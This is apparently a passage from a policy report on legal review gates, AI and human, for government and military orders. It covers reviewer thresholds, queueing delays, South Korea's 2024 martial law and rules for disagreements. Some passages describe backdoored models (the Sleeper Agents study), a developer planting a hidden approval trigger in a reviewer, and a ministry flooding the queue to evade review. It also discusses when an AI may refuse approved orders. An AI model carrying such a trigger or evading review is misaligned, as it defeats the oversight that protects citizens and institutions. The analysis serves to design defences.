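Neither ruling settles who decides whether a military use of AI is lawful, but the appeals court's reasoning could affect law-following AI. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the reason for the training was irrelevant. By that reasoning, a department might also be able to exclude a developer that trained its AI to refuse unlawful orders. If Congress required those refusals, the developer would have a much stronger case against exclusion.

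Only three days passed between Hegseth's ultimatum and the ban. A ministry could drop a reviewer hired by ordinary contract just as quickly, so the reviewer's position should be established by legislation that the ministry cannot cancel.

### Capture by the AI developer

The Defense Department also claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later retreated from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. A new version had to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers tested each version before use.

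An AI reviewer should run in the same way, but its governing body should hold the copy and test any replacement. A developer that ran the reviewer on its own servers could change the rulings overnight. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. A similar edit to a legal reviewer might affect only orders against one political party, and users would be much less likely to notice.

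Holding a fixed copy does not remove anything the developer hid in the model before delivery. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour. A dishonest developer might train a reviewer to approve any order containing a particular phrase. Planted orders would reveal this only if one happened to contain that phrase.

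The danger is greatest when one company supplies both the serving AI and the reviewer. A single hidden instruction could then make the serving AI propose an unlawful order and the reviewer approve it. The company may also have a stake in an order, since the ministry might order an investigation into it or a payment to a rival. A human review body or a reviewer from another developer should rule on such orders instead of the company's model.

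A ministry could also pressure the developer. A company that earns far more from the ministry than from the reviewer's governing body has a reason to supply a lenient model. The governing body should know about the developer's contracts with the ministry and be able to change developers without the ministry's consent. Before accepting an update to the model, the governing body could run old test orders through both versions and have a lawyer explain every ruling that changed. Refusing all updates would avoid new tampering but leave known errors in place.

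### How many reviewers must approve

Using several reviewers makes it harder to pass an unlawful order by capturing one of them. Suppose an order goes ahead if at least *k* of *n* reviewers approve it. Assume for now that honest reviewers always rule correctly.

Honest reviewers refuse an unlawful order, so it passes only if *k* captured reviewers approve it. When an order is lawful, the honest reviewers approve it, so if *c* captured reviewers refuse, *n* − *c* approvals remain. The order fails when *n* − *c* is less than *k*, so blocking it takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 captured reviewers.

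These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1. With a fixed number of reviewers, raising *k* makes it harder to pass an unlawful order and easier to block a lawful one. The last two columns of the table assume that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance, an invented figure, of capturing each reviewer independently of the others.

| Approvals needed (*n* = 5) | Captured reviewers needed to pass an unlawful order | Captured reviewers needed to block a lawful order | Chance of being able to pass an unlawful order | Chance of being able to block a lawful order |
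|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| *k* = 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| *k* = 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five reviewers to approve an order almost rules out a corrupt approval, but it lets anybody who captures one reviewer stop the ministry's work. If three approvals are enough, the panel withstands two captured reviewers whichever way they vote. More generally, suppose a panel of *n* reviewers requires *k* approvals. To keep *f* captured reviewers from approving an order by themselves, *k* must be at least *f* + 1. To keep them from blocking one, *n* − *k* must be at least *f*. The panel therefore needs at least 2*f* + 1 members.

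The right number of required approvals, *k*, depends on the order. Wrongly approving the freeze would do far more harm than delaying it, so requiring four approvals would make sense. But blocking an order to evacuate a town below a failing dam could kill people, so requiring three or fewer would be safer.

Absent reviewers have the same effect as refusals. If *k* is 4, two empty seats stop every order. Each honest reviewer who approves an unlawful order by mistake leaves the minister one fewer to capture.

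The table's assumption of independence is also optimistic. If the minister appoints three of the five reviewers, he may already have the three votes he needs. The designer should count the people or bodies that control reviewers, as well as the reviewers themselves. One hidden instruction could compromise three AI reviewers from the same developer, and one theft could compromise three signing keys stored on the same server. One possible panel would have members chosen by the governing parties in parliament, the opposition parties, the judges, the bar association and the national audit office, with AI reviewers from different developers assisting them.

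Someone who can change *k* may not need to capture any reviewers. For example, Poland's procedural law of December 2015 raised the threshold for striking down a law from a simple majority to two-thirds. With thirteen judges sitting, the government had needed seven votes to save a law. The new threshold was nine votes, so it then needed only five. The gate's list of reviewers and its value of *k* therefore need as much protection as the signing keys.

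### The objection that nobody elected the reviewer

Unlike a minister in a democracy, a reviewer with a veto doesn't answer to parliament or, through it, to voters, yet it could stop a policy that a government had promised at an election. It might do so in secret, on the advice of software that few voters understand. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the legal scholar Alexander Bickel described a similar problem with courts, where unelected judges can overrule elected officials. He called it the "counter-majoritarian difficulty".

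Jeremy Waldron developed the objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He argued that citizens disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that in a healthy democracy their elected representatives should settle such disagreements. But he was objecting to courts that strike down legislation, and he accepted that courts may hold executive officials to the law. If the emergency statute does not permit the freeze, a reviewer that stops the freeze is enforcing what elected legislators decided.

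This reply is less convincing when the law is vague. Deciding whether paying for a march connects a legislator with organised violence involves political judgment. A reviewer that always read "reasonable grounds" strictly would be making security policy, so the safeguards have to limit its power to do that.

Limiting the reviewer's scope matters most. The reviewer should judge only the orders on a list that the legislature has approved, and only whether they are legal. To refuse an order, it should have to name the provision the order breaks, so that it cannot refuse one merely because it seems unwise. Doubtful questions should go to a court.

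The ministry should be able to appeal any refusal to a court that already has the power to judge its acts. The reviewer's veto would then be provisional, and the reviewer would add little to the final power that unelected judges already hold, though this does not answer critics who also distrust courts. The people an order affects should also be able to challenge an approval once they learn of it.

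Fixed terms let elections influence the reviewer without making it obey the current government. Suppose each of five reviewers serves a single ten-year term, and one seat becomes vacant every two years. A government could influence two appointments in four years, but it would normally have to stay in office longer to influence the three needed for a majority, so voters would have a chance to remove it first. An AI reviewer could also have a fixed term, after which its governing body would have to test and approve it again.

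Parliament would give the arrangement its democratic basis by creating the reviewer, deciding its powers and confirming its members, and it could later change the law that the reviewer applies. Confirmation by an ordinary majority is a weak safeguard where the government controls parliament. Germany requires two-thirds majorities to elect the judges of its Federal Constitutional Court, who serve a single twelve-year term. Such a rule can cause deadlock. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three candidates after support for one collapsed, and it did not fill the seats until September. Germany had prepared for longer delays by amending its constitution in December 2024 so that one chamber of parliament can elect a judge if the other fails to.

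Parliament should not be able to overrule an individual refusal by an ordinary vote, because the government's majority could then authorise the freeze against the minority the reviewer was protecting. In the United States, Congress could not take such a power without amending the Constitution, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overturn individual executive decisions only by passing a bill and sending it to the President. A government that disagrees with the reviewer's reading of the emergency statute can ask parliament to amend the statute. It would have to do so in public, and the new law would still have to respect the constitutional protection of legislators.

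## Getting a ruling in time

A minister who cannot control an honest reviewer may still be able to act before the reviewer rules. If he freezes legislators' accounts on Monday and the ruling comes on Thursday, it comes too late for Wednesday's vote of confidence. Whoever designs the review process therefore has to compare how long each reviewer takes with how long each order can wait.

### How long each reviewer takes

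An AI reviewer could probably read an order and its file and issue a ruling within seconds or minutes, though it might have to wait longer for attestations from outside bodies. Nobody seems to have timed such a reviewer on government orders.

People are much slower, so O'Keefe and colleagues consider it too inefficient for an AI agent to consult lawyers on every legal question. If each of the ministry's 10,000 daily orders raised one question that took a lawyer ten minutes, the ministry would need about 208 lawyers working eight hours a day. Each order would also wait at least ten minutes, however many lawyers there were.

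A judge who treats a case as urgent can rule within a day. In the deportation flights case, Judge Boasberg protected the first five Venezuelans about eight and a half hours after they sued. A judge on permanent duty, with the file already open, might need only an hour. A full constitutional court usually takes weeks or months.

Even a day's delay can be too long. In the prison example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a prisoner needs an emergency court order to save his eyesight, but his lawyer cannot return his call until the next day, which is too late.

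### South Korea's martial law

At 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activities. Troops reached the election commission's headquarters six minutes after the announcement (The Korea Times, 2024). The Assembly secretariat said police closed the Assembly's gates and helicopters brought in about 230 soldiers (The Korea Times, 2024, in a separate report). A military decree banning political activity took effect at 11 p.m. (translated in The War Zone's *Surprise martial law declaration throws South Korea into turmoil*).

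The last column of the table assumes that each order reached the reviewer at the moment of the declaration, and it uses invented review times of one minute for an AI reviewer and one hour for a duty judge.

| Event | Time after the declaration | Who could have ruled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Troops reach the election commission | 6 minutes | AI |
| Police close the Assembly's gates | 23 minutes | AI |
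| The decree takes effect | 33 minutes | AI |
| The first helicopters reach the Assembly | 1 hour 21 minutes | AI, duty judge |
| The Assembly votes to end martial law | About 2½ hours | AI, duty judge |
| Yoon's government lifts martial law | About 6 hours | AI, duty judge |
| The Constitutional Court removes Yoon | 122 days | AI, duty judge, full court |

A judge who took as long as Boasberg would have ruled just before 7 a.m., more than two hours after martial law had ended.

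The troops could hardly have reached the election commission in six minutes unless somebody had sent them beforehand. If a gate had controlled that deployment, the reviewer would have received the order before the broadcast, when martial law could not yet justify it. The time for review starts when an order reaches the gate, which may be well before the public hears of it.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *The Election Commission*, the soldiers took the phones of five staff on night duty and occupied the office for about 3 hours 20 minutes. The commission said the soldiers had removed no internal documents. If they had copied its data, a later ruling could not have ensured that every copy was destroyed.

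An AI reviewer would have been fast enough, but it might not have been able to judge whether the country faced a real emergency. A president can claim to have secret intelligence, and a judge would want to see it. But the reviewer could have checked in seconds whether the declaration had the required signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers. *SPECIAL NOTE*, a translation of the Constitutional Court's verdict, records that Yoon declared martial law without them.

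The court also found that Yoon had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside the Assembly. This violated the Assembly's constitutional right to demand an end to martial law. A reviewer could have refused that order without deciding whether there was an emergency, because even valid martial law would not have allowed it.

The Assembly provided the fastest binding check. Reuters' *South Korea’s short-lived martial law* explains that the Constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members request it. The speaker reached the chamber at about 12.35 a.m. and opened the session twelve minutes later, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. At around 1 a.m. all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. Soldiers had broken windows to enter the building but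 had not reached the chamber.

The court attributed the quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. AI systems that obeyed at once might not have left the members time to vote, so a country that automated its army could not rely on having the same two and a half hours.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon on 4 April 2025, 111 days after the Assembly impeached him. Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* compares this with the court's two earlier presidential impeachment cases, which took 63 and 91 days. The law sets a limit of 180 days, though lawyers generally treat it as advisory. In Yoon's case, the court heard sixteen witnesses, held eleven hearings and deliberated for 38 days after the last hearing.

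Deciding whether to remove a president takes more work than ruling on one order, so these figures probably overstate how long the court would need to judge a troop deployment. Still, no full court could have heard both sides in the 23 minutes before the police closed the gates. A court that reviews such orders needs a duty judge who can suspend them until the full court decides.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

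In urgent cases, surveillance law lets the government act before its decision is reviewed. In Britain, a minister who considers a warrant urgent can issue it without the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, which the "double lock" normally requires. Under *Lawful interception of communications*, a part of the Investigatory Powers Act, the minister must tell a commissioner, who has until the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued to approve or refuse it. A warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could therefore remain in force for a week without approval.

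If the commissioner refuses, the warrant lapses and the minister cannot renew it. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* then requires the agency to stop acting under the warrant as soon as reasonably practicable. The commissioner can order it to destroy what it collected or restrict how it uses the material. But a refusal does not make anything the agency has already done under the warrant unlawful.

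These rules would suit the minister who wants to freeze the legislators' accounts. If he acted on Monday, the reviewer would have until the end of Thursday to rule. A refusal on Thursday would release the money a day after Wednesday's vote, and the freeze would count as lawful until the refusal.

Under the American emergency rule, set out in govinfo's *§ 1805. Issuance of order*, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance before a court order if he reasonably determines that there is an emergency and that the facts would justify an order. He must have a judge informed at the same time and apply to the court within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must end after seven days, or sooner if the court refuses the application or the government gets the information it wanted.

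If no order follows, the government cannot use the information as evidence in any court or official proceeding. Federal officers also cannot use or disclose information about an American without that person's consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. Under a 2013 version of the law on Justia, the judge must also notify any American named in the application, although she can postpone the notice.

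A weakness of the American rule is that the Attorney General both authorises the surveillance and assesses whether officials obey the limits on its results. A ministry's emergency rule should give that assessment to the reviewer.

Both countries have also extended their deadlines. The original American law of 1978 (*92 STAT. 1792*) allowed only 24 hours. Britain temporarily extended its limit from three working days to nine in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. An institution that uses an emergency rule should not be able to extend the rule's deadline.

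An AI can also do far more than a human agency before the deadline. In seven days, the ministry's AI would carry out 70,000 orders. Each emergency exception should therefore cover only one order and require a named official to explain the urgency. There should also be a limit on how many exceptions can await review at once.

Stopping an act may require another order. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a commissioner who has refused to approve some hacking warrants authorise further interference with equipment, because an agency may need to enter a device again to remove its software. Likewise, the gate should always allow an instruction to release a frozen account.

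Acting first works reasonably well for surveillance because the government gains information, and a judge can later order that information destroyed or exclude it from a trial. It fails when the act itself achieves the government's aim and can't be reversed, as when a strike kills someone. For the freeze, the nearest equivalent to excluding evidence would be annulling the vote of confidence, but then nobody would know who was entitled to govern until the court had ruled. The ministry should have to wait for approval in such cases.

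### How queues grow

A reviewer that is fast enough for each order can still be too slow if many orders arrive together. Suppose a panel can decide *μ* cases an hour and *λ* cases arrive each hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its ruling is:

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

A panel that can decide 20 orders an hour takes half an hour on average to return a ruling if 18 orders arrive each hour, and two hours if 19.5 arrive. In both cases, the panel spends only about three minutes on a typical order, which spends the rest of the time waiting.

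| Arrivals per hour (*μ* = 20) | Average time to a ruling | Share taking more than two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | Under 0.01% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | Under 0.01% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 1.8% |
| 19 | 1 hour | 14% |
| 19.5 | 2 hours | 37% |
| 19.9 | 10 hours | 82% |

When 20 or more orders arrive an hour, delays keep growing. The rule that sent the reviewer one order in twenty would send this panel 500 a day. Even working around the clock, the panel could review only 480, so the backlog would grow by 20 orders a day.

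The formula assumes that orders arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that decision times vary randomly, with many short cases and a few long ones. It also assumes that the panel handles one case at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a case. If every ruling took exactly three minutes, the average time to a ruling at 18 arrivals an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 16.5. A few cases that took all day would raise the average.

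The result is also a long-run average, which the queue could take days to reach at 19.5 arrivals an hour. The formula therefore overstates the delay from a short surge of random arrivals. A different formula applies to judges who work separately, but their delays also rise steeply near full capacity. Twenty cases an hour is a lot for human judges, since it would take about 23 of Britain's commissioners working eight-hour days at their 2024 pace.

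A ministry that wants to delay the reviewer will plan its orders to lengthen the queue. It could raise arrivals from 18 an hour to 19.5 with only 36 extra orders a day, few enough to hide among 10,000. Or it could submit 480 complicated but lawful licence suspensions at midnight and the freeze one minute later, so that the panel would need about 24 hours to reach the freeze. If the gate released any order that had waited a day, the ministry could carry out the freeze without a ruling.

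### Defences and their costs

Tiered review keeps simple cases away from the judges. An AI could rule on most orders within minutes, a duty judge could take the serious ones, and a full court could answer new legal questions. But some difficult orders will look simple and never reach a judge, and an order that moves up through all three tiers takes longer than one sent straight to the court.

Reserving capacity for the most serious orders keeps other cases from delaying them. Suppose one of the 18 cases the panel receives each hour involves an irreversible act, and the panel sets aside enough time to decide four such cases an hour. These would take 20 minutes on average, however many licence suspensions the ministry submitted. But the panel could decide only 16 of the other 17 cases each hour, so their queue would grow without limit. The panel would have to add judges, who would sometimes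 be idle, or let the reserved judges help with ordinary cases when they were free.

The reviewer should decide which cases use the reserved capacity, because the ministry could otherwise flood that queue too. The reviewer could also keep a separate queue for each institution, so that a ministry submitting hundreds of needless orders would delay only its own cases. But in a real disaster, an honest ministry might have hundreds of urgent orders and need capacity that other institutions were not using.

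Ruling on whole classes of orders allows the legal work to be done before an emergency. In South Korea, a court could have ruled years earlier that no emergency order may stop members of the Assembly from meeting to vote. A gate could then have applied that ruling within seconds. But a general ruling can miss unusual facts, such as a bomb in the chamber that forces the police to clear it. Some courts, including American federal courts, also decide only actual disputes and do not give advisory opinions, so another body would have to make such rulings.

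Refusing an irreversible order when time runs out removes the ministry's reason to flood the reviewer. The cost falls on lawful orders that cannot wait, and a foreign power that found a way to flood the queue could paralyse the government. The gate should therefore accept orders only from authenticated officials. For a few kinds of order, waiting is itself irreversible, so the default has to depend on what delay would do as well as on what the order would do. One possible set of rules is:

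| Order | How long it can wait | Who rules | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a business licence for a minor breach | Weeks | AI | Refer to a human |
| Freeze a suspected trafficker's account | Minutes, before the money moves | AI, then a duty judge | Freeze for 24 hours, then release |
| Deport a person | Usually days | Judge | Refuse |
| Freeze the legislators' accounts | Until a judge has ruled | Duty judge, then constitutional court | Refuse |
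| Evacuate a town below a failing dam | Minutes | AI, then a judge afterwards | Proceed |

The ministry could describe the freeze on the legislators' accounts as an urgent freeze on suspected traffickers, so the gate should check who holds the account before it applies the shorter time limit. A 24-hour freeze should never restart without a judge's approval, since the ministry could otherwise keep an account frozen by issuing a new order every day.

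### The speed of military targeting

The conflict between speed and review is most serious in war. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A deadly strike on a school in Iran had already drawn attention to the Pentagon's use of AI in targeting.

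An invented example illustrates the critics' concern. If an AI proposed 80 targets an hour to one officer, she would have 45 seconds for each. She could confirm that a file existed, but she could hardly check whether a photograph was recent or whether the building had become a school. Giving each target 20 minutes would require about 27 officers. Requiring her signature without providing those officers would create a record of approval for targets that had received little review.

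Militaries also have a strong reason to act quickly. A missile may leave a ship's crew less than a minute to respond, and an army that waits for a judge may lose people whom a quicker decision would have saved. An outside legal authority could not rule on each interception, but it could rule in advance on when the ship's AI may fire, for example only at objects approaching at high speed with no civilian identification, and review the records afterwards.

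The same argument is much weaker for a fixed target. An army that has chosen a building days before a strike can usually wait several hours for a legal ruling, because it sets the schedule. A moving target falls in between, because waiting may let an enemy commander escape, while a mistaken strike may kill his neighbours. A legal authority could review the target and the rules for attacking it beforehand, leaving only the latest facts to check in the final minutes. An AI could check new images for signs of civilians, and the gate could hold the strike if those images were missing or contradicted the approved file. The army would need to accept before the operation began that some lawful targets would escape as a result.

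## Settling disagreements between components

An urgent order may get conflicting answers. The serving AI might refuse to freeze the legislators' accounts while one reviewer approves the freeze, another rejects it, and the ministry's lawyers write a memorandum supporting it. The gate can only release or hold an order, so the designer has to decide in advance whose answer counts.

### Who should prevail

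If the serving AI would carry out an order but the reviewer rejects it, the reviewer should prevail, because its purpose is to stop unlawful orders that the institution's own system would let through. The case where the reviewer approves an order but the AI refuses it is harder, and the answer depends on why the AI objects.

When two reviewers of equal rank disagree, the next step is to find out why. One may have read a bank record that clears a legislator, while the other never saw it. In that case, both should read it and rule again. If they agree on the facts but read the statute differently, more evidence will not help, and a court should answer the legal question.

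When a reviewer and the institution's lawyers disagree, the reviewer's view should prevail until a court decides, because the lawyers work for the party whose order is in doubt. A dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that protects bank customers, shows the danger of letting those lawyers decide. The bureau gets its money from the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute* reports that in November 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel interpreted "earnings" as profit after interest costs. By that definition, the Federal Reserve was making a loss and had nothing to give, so the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request more funding.

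Three federal district judges have since rejected this reading, most recently in September 2026. The third, Judge Ann Aiken, pointed out that the office had deducted only interest and ignored other expenses. The opinion was binding inside the executive, and it took judges outside the executive to reject it.

Once a court has decided a question, the reviewer should follow its decision, even if the reviewer thinks the court was wrong. If important facts have changed since the judgment, the reviewer should pause the order and ask the court again. If the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, the reviewer still decides the question.

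When two courts disagree, the higher one prevails, but courts of equal rank can contradict each other. On 7 April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the government's approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. The same day, a federal judge in Washington State told the government not to reduce the drug's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The Texas judge had delayed his order for a week to allow an appeal, and the Supreme Court put the order on hold on 21 April. When orders conflict like this, a gate should leave things as they are until a higher court decides between them.

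Different results do not always conflict. The two courts that ruled on the designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk applied different statutes, so a gate could have complied with both rulings by lifting one designation and keeping the other.

### Four decision rules

Suppose three reviewers consider the freeze and one refuses it. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | What happens to the freeze | Main advantage | Main weakness |
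|---|---|---|---|
| Any refusal stops the order | It stops | A defect that only one reviewer notices is enough | One faulty or captured reviewer can block lawful orders |
| Majority vote | It goes ahead | One bad reviewer cannot decide the result | The majority can outvote the only reviewer who found the defect |
| Ranked hierarchy | The highest-ranking reviewer decides | There is always an answer | Everything depends on that reviewer |
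| Referral to a court | It waits for the court's answer | The answer has legal authority and can settle later orders | It is slow |

A majority vote works best when reviewers have the same information and make different mistakes, but it works badly when one of them knows something important that the others do not. For example, if one reviewer has found that the emergency used to justify a freeze ended yesterday, approval from the other two does not make the freeze lawful.

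A hierarchy suits legal authorities better than AI reviewers. A constitutional court already outranks an ordinary judge, but a designer who ranked three models by test score and always followed the top one would gain nothing from the other two.

For irreversible orders, the designer can combine two of these rules, so that any reviewer's refusal holds the order and a court then decides the disputed question of law. A mistaken refusal delays the ministry but does less damage than a final one would, because the ministry can still get a lawful order approved. For orders that are easy to undo, approval by a majority of reviewers is enough.

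The court should receive only the legal question, not the whole order. For example, it might decide whether the emergency statute covers a sitting legislator's bank account, while the AI reviewers decide what the evidence against each legislator proves. This also limits the court's workload. If the reviewers ruled on 500 orders a day and disagreed about the law in 2 per cent of them (an invented figure), they would have ten disagreements a day, but many would raise the same question, which the court would need to answer only once.

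### The presumption that orders are lawful

Armies settle most disagreements about legality in the commander's favour. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it takes the risk of being wrong. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime.

Under a related rule, soldiers who obey an unlawful order have a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley could not rely on this defence, and a court-martial convicted him of murder for his part in the My Lai massacre. Shulkitas (2026) notes in *The Discipline of Refusal* that officers now learn to refuse orders to fire on noncombatants or to kill enemies who surrender.

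This presumption makes sense for soldiers, who often have only seconds to act, know only part of the situation and have little legal training. If they stopped to debate every doubtful order, their unit might lose a battle. The commander who gave the order can answer for it later.

None of this applies to a reviewer. It has the file and legal knowledge, and its only task is to decide whether the order is lawful. A reviewer that approved everything except obvious crimes would almost certainly approve the freeze, because a real statute appears to authorise it.

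The presumption reflects the fact that most orders are lawful. A reviewer should take this into account when it estimates the chance that an order is unlawful, but should not then also presume that the order is lawful. Suppose that 10 of the 500 orders it receives are unlawful, and that a particular warning sign appears in 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 5 per cent of lawful ones (all invented figures). The sign will appear in about 9 unlawful orders and 24 or 25 lawful ones, so an order with the sign has about a 27 per cent chance of being unlawful. Such an order is not manifestly unlawful, and a soldier would have to obey it. But if the order is to freeze a legislator's account, the reviewer should stop it, because 27 per cent is far above the 5 per cent threshold suggested earlier for that action.

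The military rule is a better model for the serving AI, which often sees only one step of a larger plan and has to work quickly. The serving AI can presume that routine orders are lawful and refuse only clear violations, as long as a reviewer examines serious orders.

### Refusing an order after approval

It is less obvious whether the serving AI may still refuse an order that the reviewer has approved. The main argument for letting it refuse is that the approval may be wrong or corrupt. If the AI must obey every approved order, a minister who gains control of the reviewer faces no further resistance. Human officials remain responsible when a lawyer approves an order. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that American officials are legally protected from punishment at work for refusing to break the law, and that they may face prosecution under a later president if they break it.

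The main argument against giving the AI a veto is that the veto would have no legal authority. A judge may have spent a day examining evidence that the AI has never seen. If the AI could still refuse, its developer would in effect have the final say on what the government may do. The Defense Department objected to Anthropic's usage limits for a similar reason. Anyone who tampered with the AI could also paralyse the ministry, and some refusals would be mistakes.

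If the AI objects to an instruction that the reviewer has approved, its reason for objecting should determine what happens next. If the AI has found a new fact, such as a court order the reviewer did not have, it should pause and send that fact to the reviewer. Pausing does not defy the approval, because the reviewer gave it without knowing the new fact.

If the AI merely reads the law differently, it should record its objection and carry out the order. Shulkitas similarly proposes that an officer who receives a lawful order that seems to threaten the constitution should put the concern in writing and send a copy to an inspector general. The commander would keep the power to proceed. Shulkitas argues that one officer may see only part of a larger pattern, and that a written record lets someone with a wider view recognise it. Objections from a ministry's AI could serve the same purpose if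 they went straight to an outside body.

The AI should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot peaceful demonstrators, even if the reviewer has approved them. It should also alert a court. The refusal need not stop the government, because the ministry could still ask a human official to carry out the order. That official could refuse too, and could face prosecution for obeying. In the rare cases where the AI is wrong, its refusal would delay a lawful order. The AI should have almost no room to refuse approved orders that protect life, such as the dam evacuation.

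### The doctrinal paradox

Three honest and competent reviewers can reach a contradictory result. Suppose the freeze is lawful only if the statute authorises it and the constitution permits it, and the reviewers answer as follows:

| Reviewer | Does the statute authorise it? | Does the constitution permit it? | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| B | Yes | No | Refuse |
| C | No | Yes | Refuse |
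| Majority | Yes | Yes | Refuse |

Most of the reviewers think the statute authorises the freeze, and most think the constitution permits it, yet most also think the freeze is unlawful. Legal scholars call this problem the doctrinal paradox. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed it in *The One and the Many* (1993), a study of courts with several judges.

If the gate counts votes on the result, it stops the freeze by two votes to one. The panel then cannot give a majority reason for the refusal, because there is no majority for the view that the freeze breaks the statute, or for the view that it breaks the constitution. The ministry would not know what to change before trying again.

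If the gate counts votes on each condition, it releases the freeze and the panel can give coherent reasons, even though two of the three reviewers believe the order is unlawful. Suppose the freeze must also rest on adequate evidence, and each reviewer rejects a different one of the three conditions. Each condition then passes two to one, so the gate would release an order that all three reviewers consider unlawful.

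Counting votes on each condition separately also gives reviewers a reason to misreport their views. Reviewer B could stop the freeze by pretending to think that the statute does not authorise it. She would gain nothing by lying if the reviewers voted on the result instead.

Courts have no settled practice on whether to count judges' votes on each issue or on the overall result. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a man convicted of murder should get a new trial because prosecutors had used his confession to a fellow prisoner, who was an FBI informant. Five of the nine justices held that the confession was coerced, a different five held that using a coerced confession could sometimes be a harmless error, and another five held that it was not harmless in this case. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought the confession was not coerced, and voting on that view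 would have made him the fifth justice to uphold the conviction. Instead, he accepted the majority's view on coercion to give the lower court a clear answer, and the man got a new trial.

The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent:

| Actual legal position | Mistake | Voting on the result | Voting on each condition |
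|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Wrongly refused | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| Only one holds | Wrongly approved | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Neither holds | Wrongly approved | 0.03% | 0.08% |

Voting on each condition stops noticeably fewer lawful orders and passes slightly more unlawful ones. That is a good trade-off for permit renewals, but for the freeze the designer can do better by looking at the pattern of votes. If each legal question starts at even odds, two yes votes and one no vote leave a 90 per cent chance that the answer is yes. If both questions split this way, the chance that both answers are yes is 0.9², or 81 per cent. The remaining 19 per cent chance that the freeze is unlawful is too high for an irreversible act against legislators.

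Even odds are a fair starting point for a new and disputed question. If the order were of a type that is nearly always lawful, it would be much less likely to be illegal after the same split vote.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no clever voting rule can remove the problem. They imposed three conditions on a voting procedure:

- It accepts any consistent set of answers from each member.
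- It treats all members alike.
- It settles each question only by the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

They showed that when the questions are logically connected, as they are here, no procedure can meet all three conditions and always give a complete and consistent set of answers. Letting one senior reviewer decide does not treat the reviewers equally. Voting only on the result, or only on the conditions for it, does not treat every question the same way.

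Referral gives up completeness instead, since the panel admits that it has no joint answer and asks someone else. This is the best choice for the freeze. The gate should hold the order, and the panel should publish its votes on both conditions and send the two legal questions to a court. Those votes should not bind the panel in later cases. If they did, it would have to treat both questions as settled in the ministry's favour and approve the next identical freeze, after declining to approve this one.

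### The dispute over withheld funds

All of these rules assume that somebody has to obey the answer. An American dispute over public spending shows what can happen when an institution does not accept the reviewer's authority. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checks whether the executive is following the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act limits the president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the president can propose cancelling such spending and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. If Congress has not passed a bill to cancel the spending by then, the president must make the money available.

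Since 2025 GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke this law. Its findings cover money for medical research, preschool education, museums and libraries, and disaster relief. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, published on 7 October 2026, reports another violation. The department had cut the staff who managed health research grants and then withheld the money.

Vought, who is also the White House budget director, called GAO "hyper partisan" and accused it of changing its legal views depending on which party holds the White House (Roll Call, *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says*, 2026). Critics can point to 2021, when GAO accepted President Biden's pause in building a border wall as a permissible delay. But of the ten recent decisions GAO lists, all involving the Trump administration, four found a violation, four found none and two were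 mixed. In *Department of the Interior*, for example, GAO accepted a thirty-day pause in a water recycling programme as an ordinary delay. This record doesn't prove that GAO is right about the law, but it is hard to explain if GAO simply wanted to rule against the president.

The White House also says that GAO cannot bind it, because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. This objection has some constitutional support. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the power to carry out a budget law, because Congress can remove him from office. In the United States, a reviewer whose rulings bind the executive would therefore probably have to be a court.

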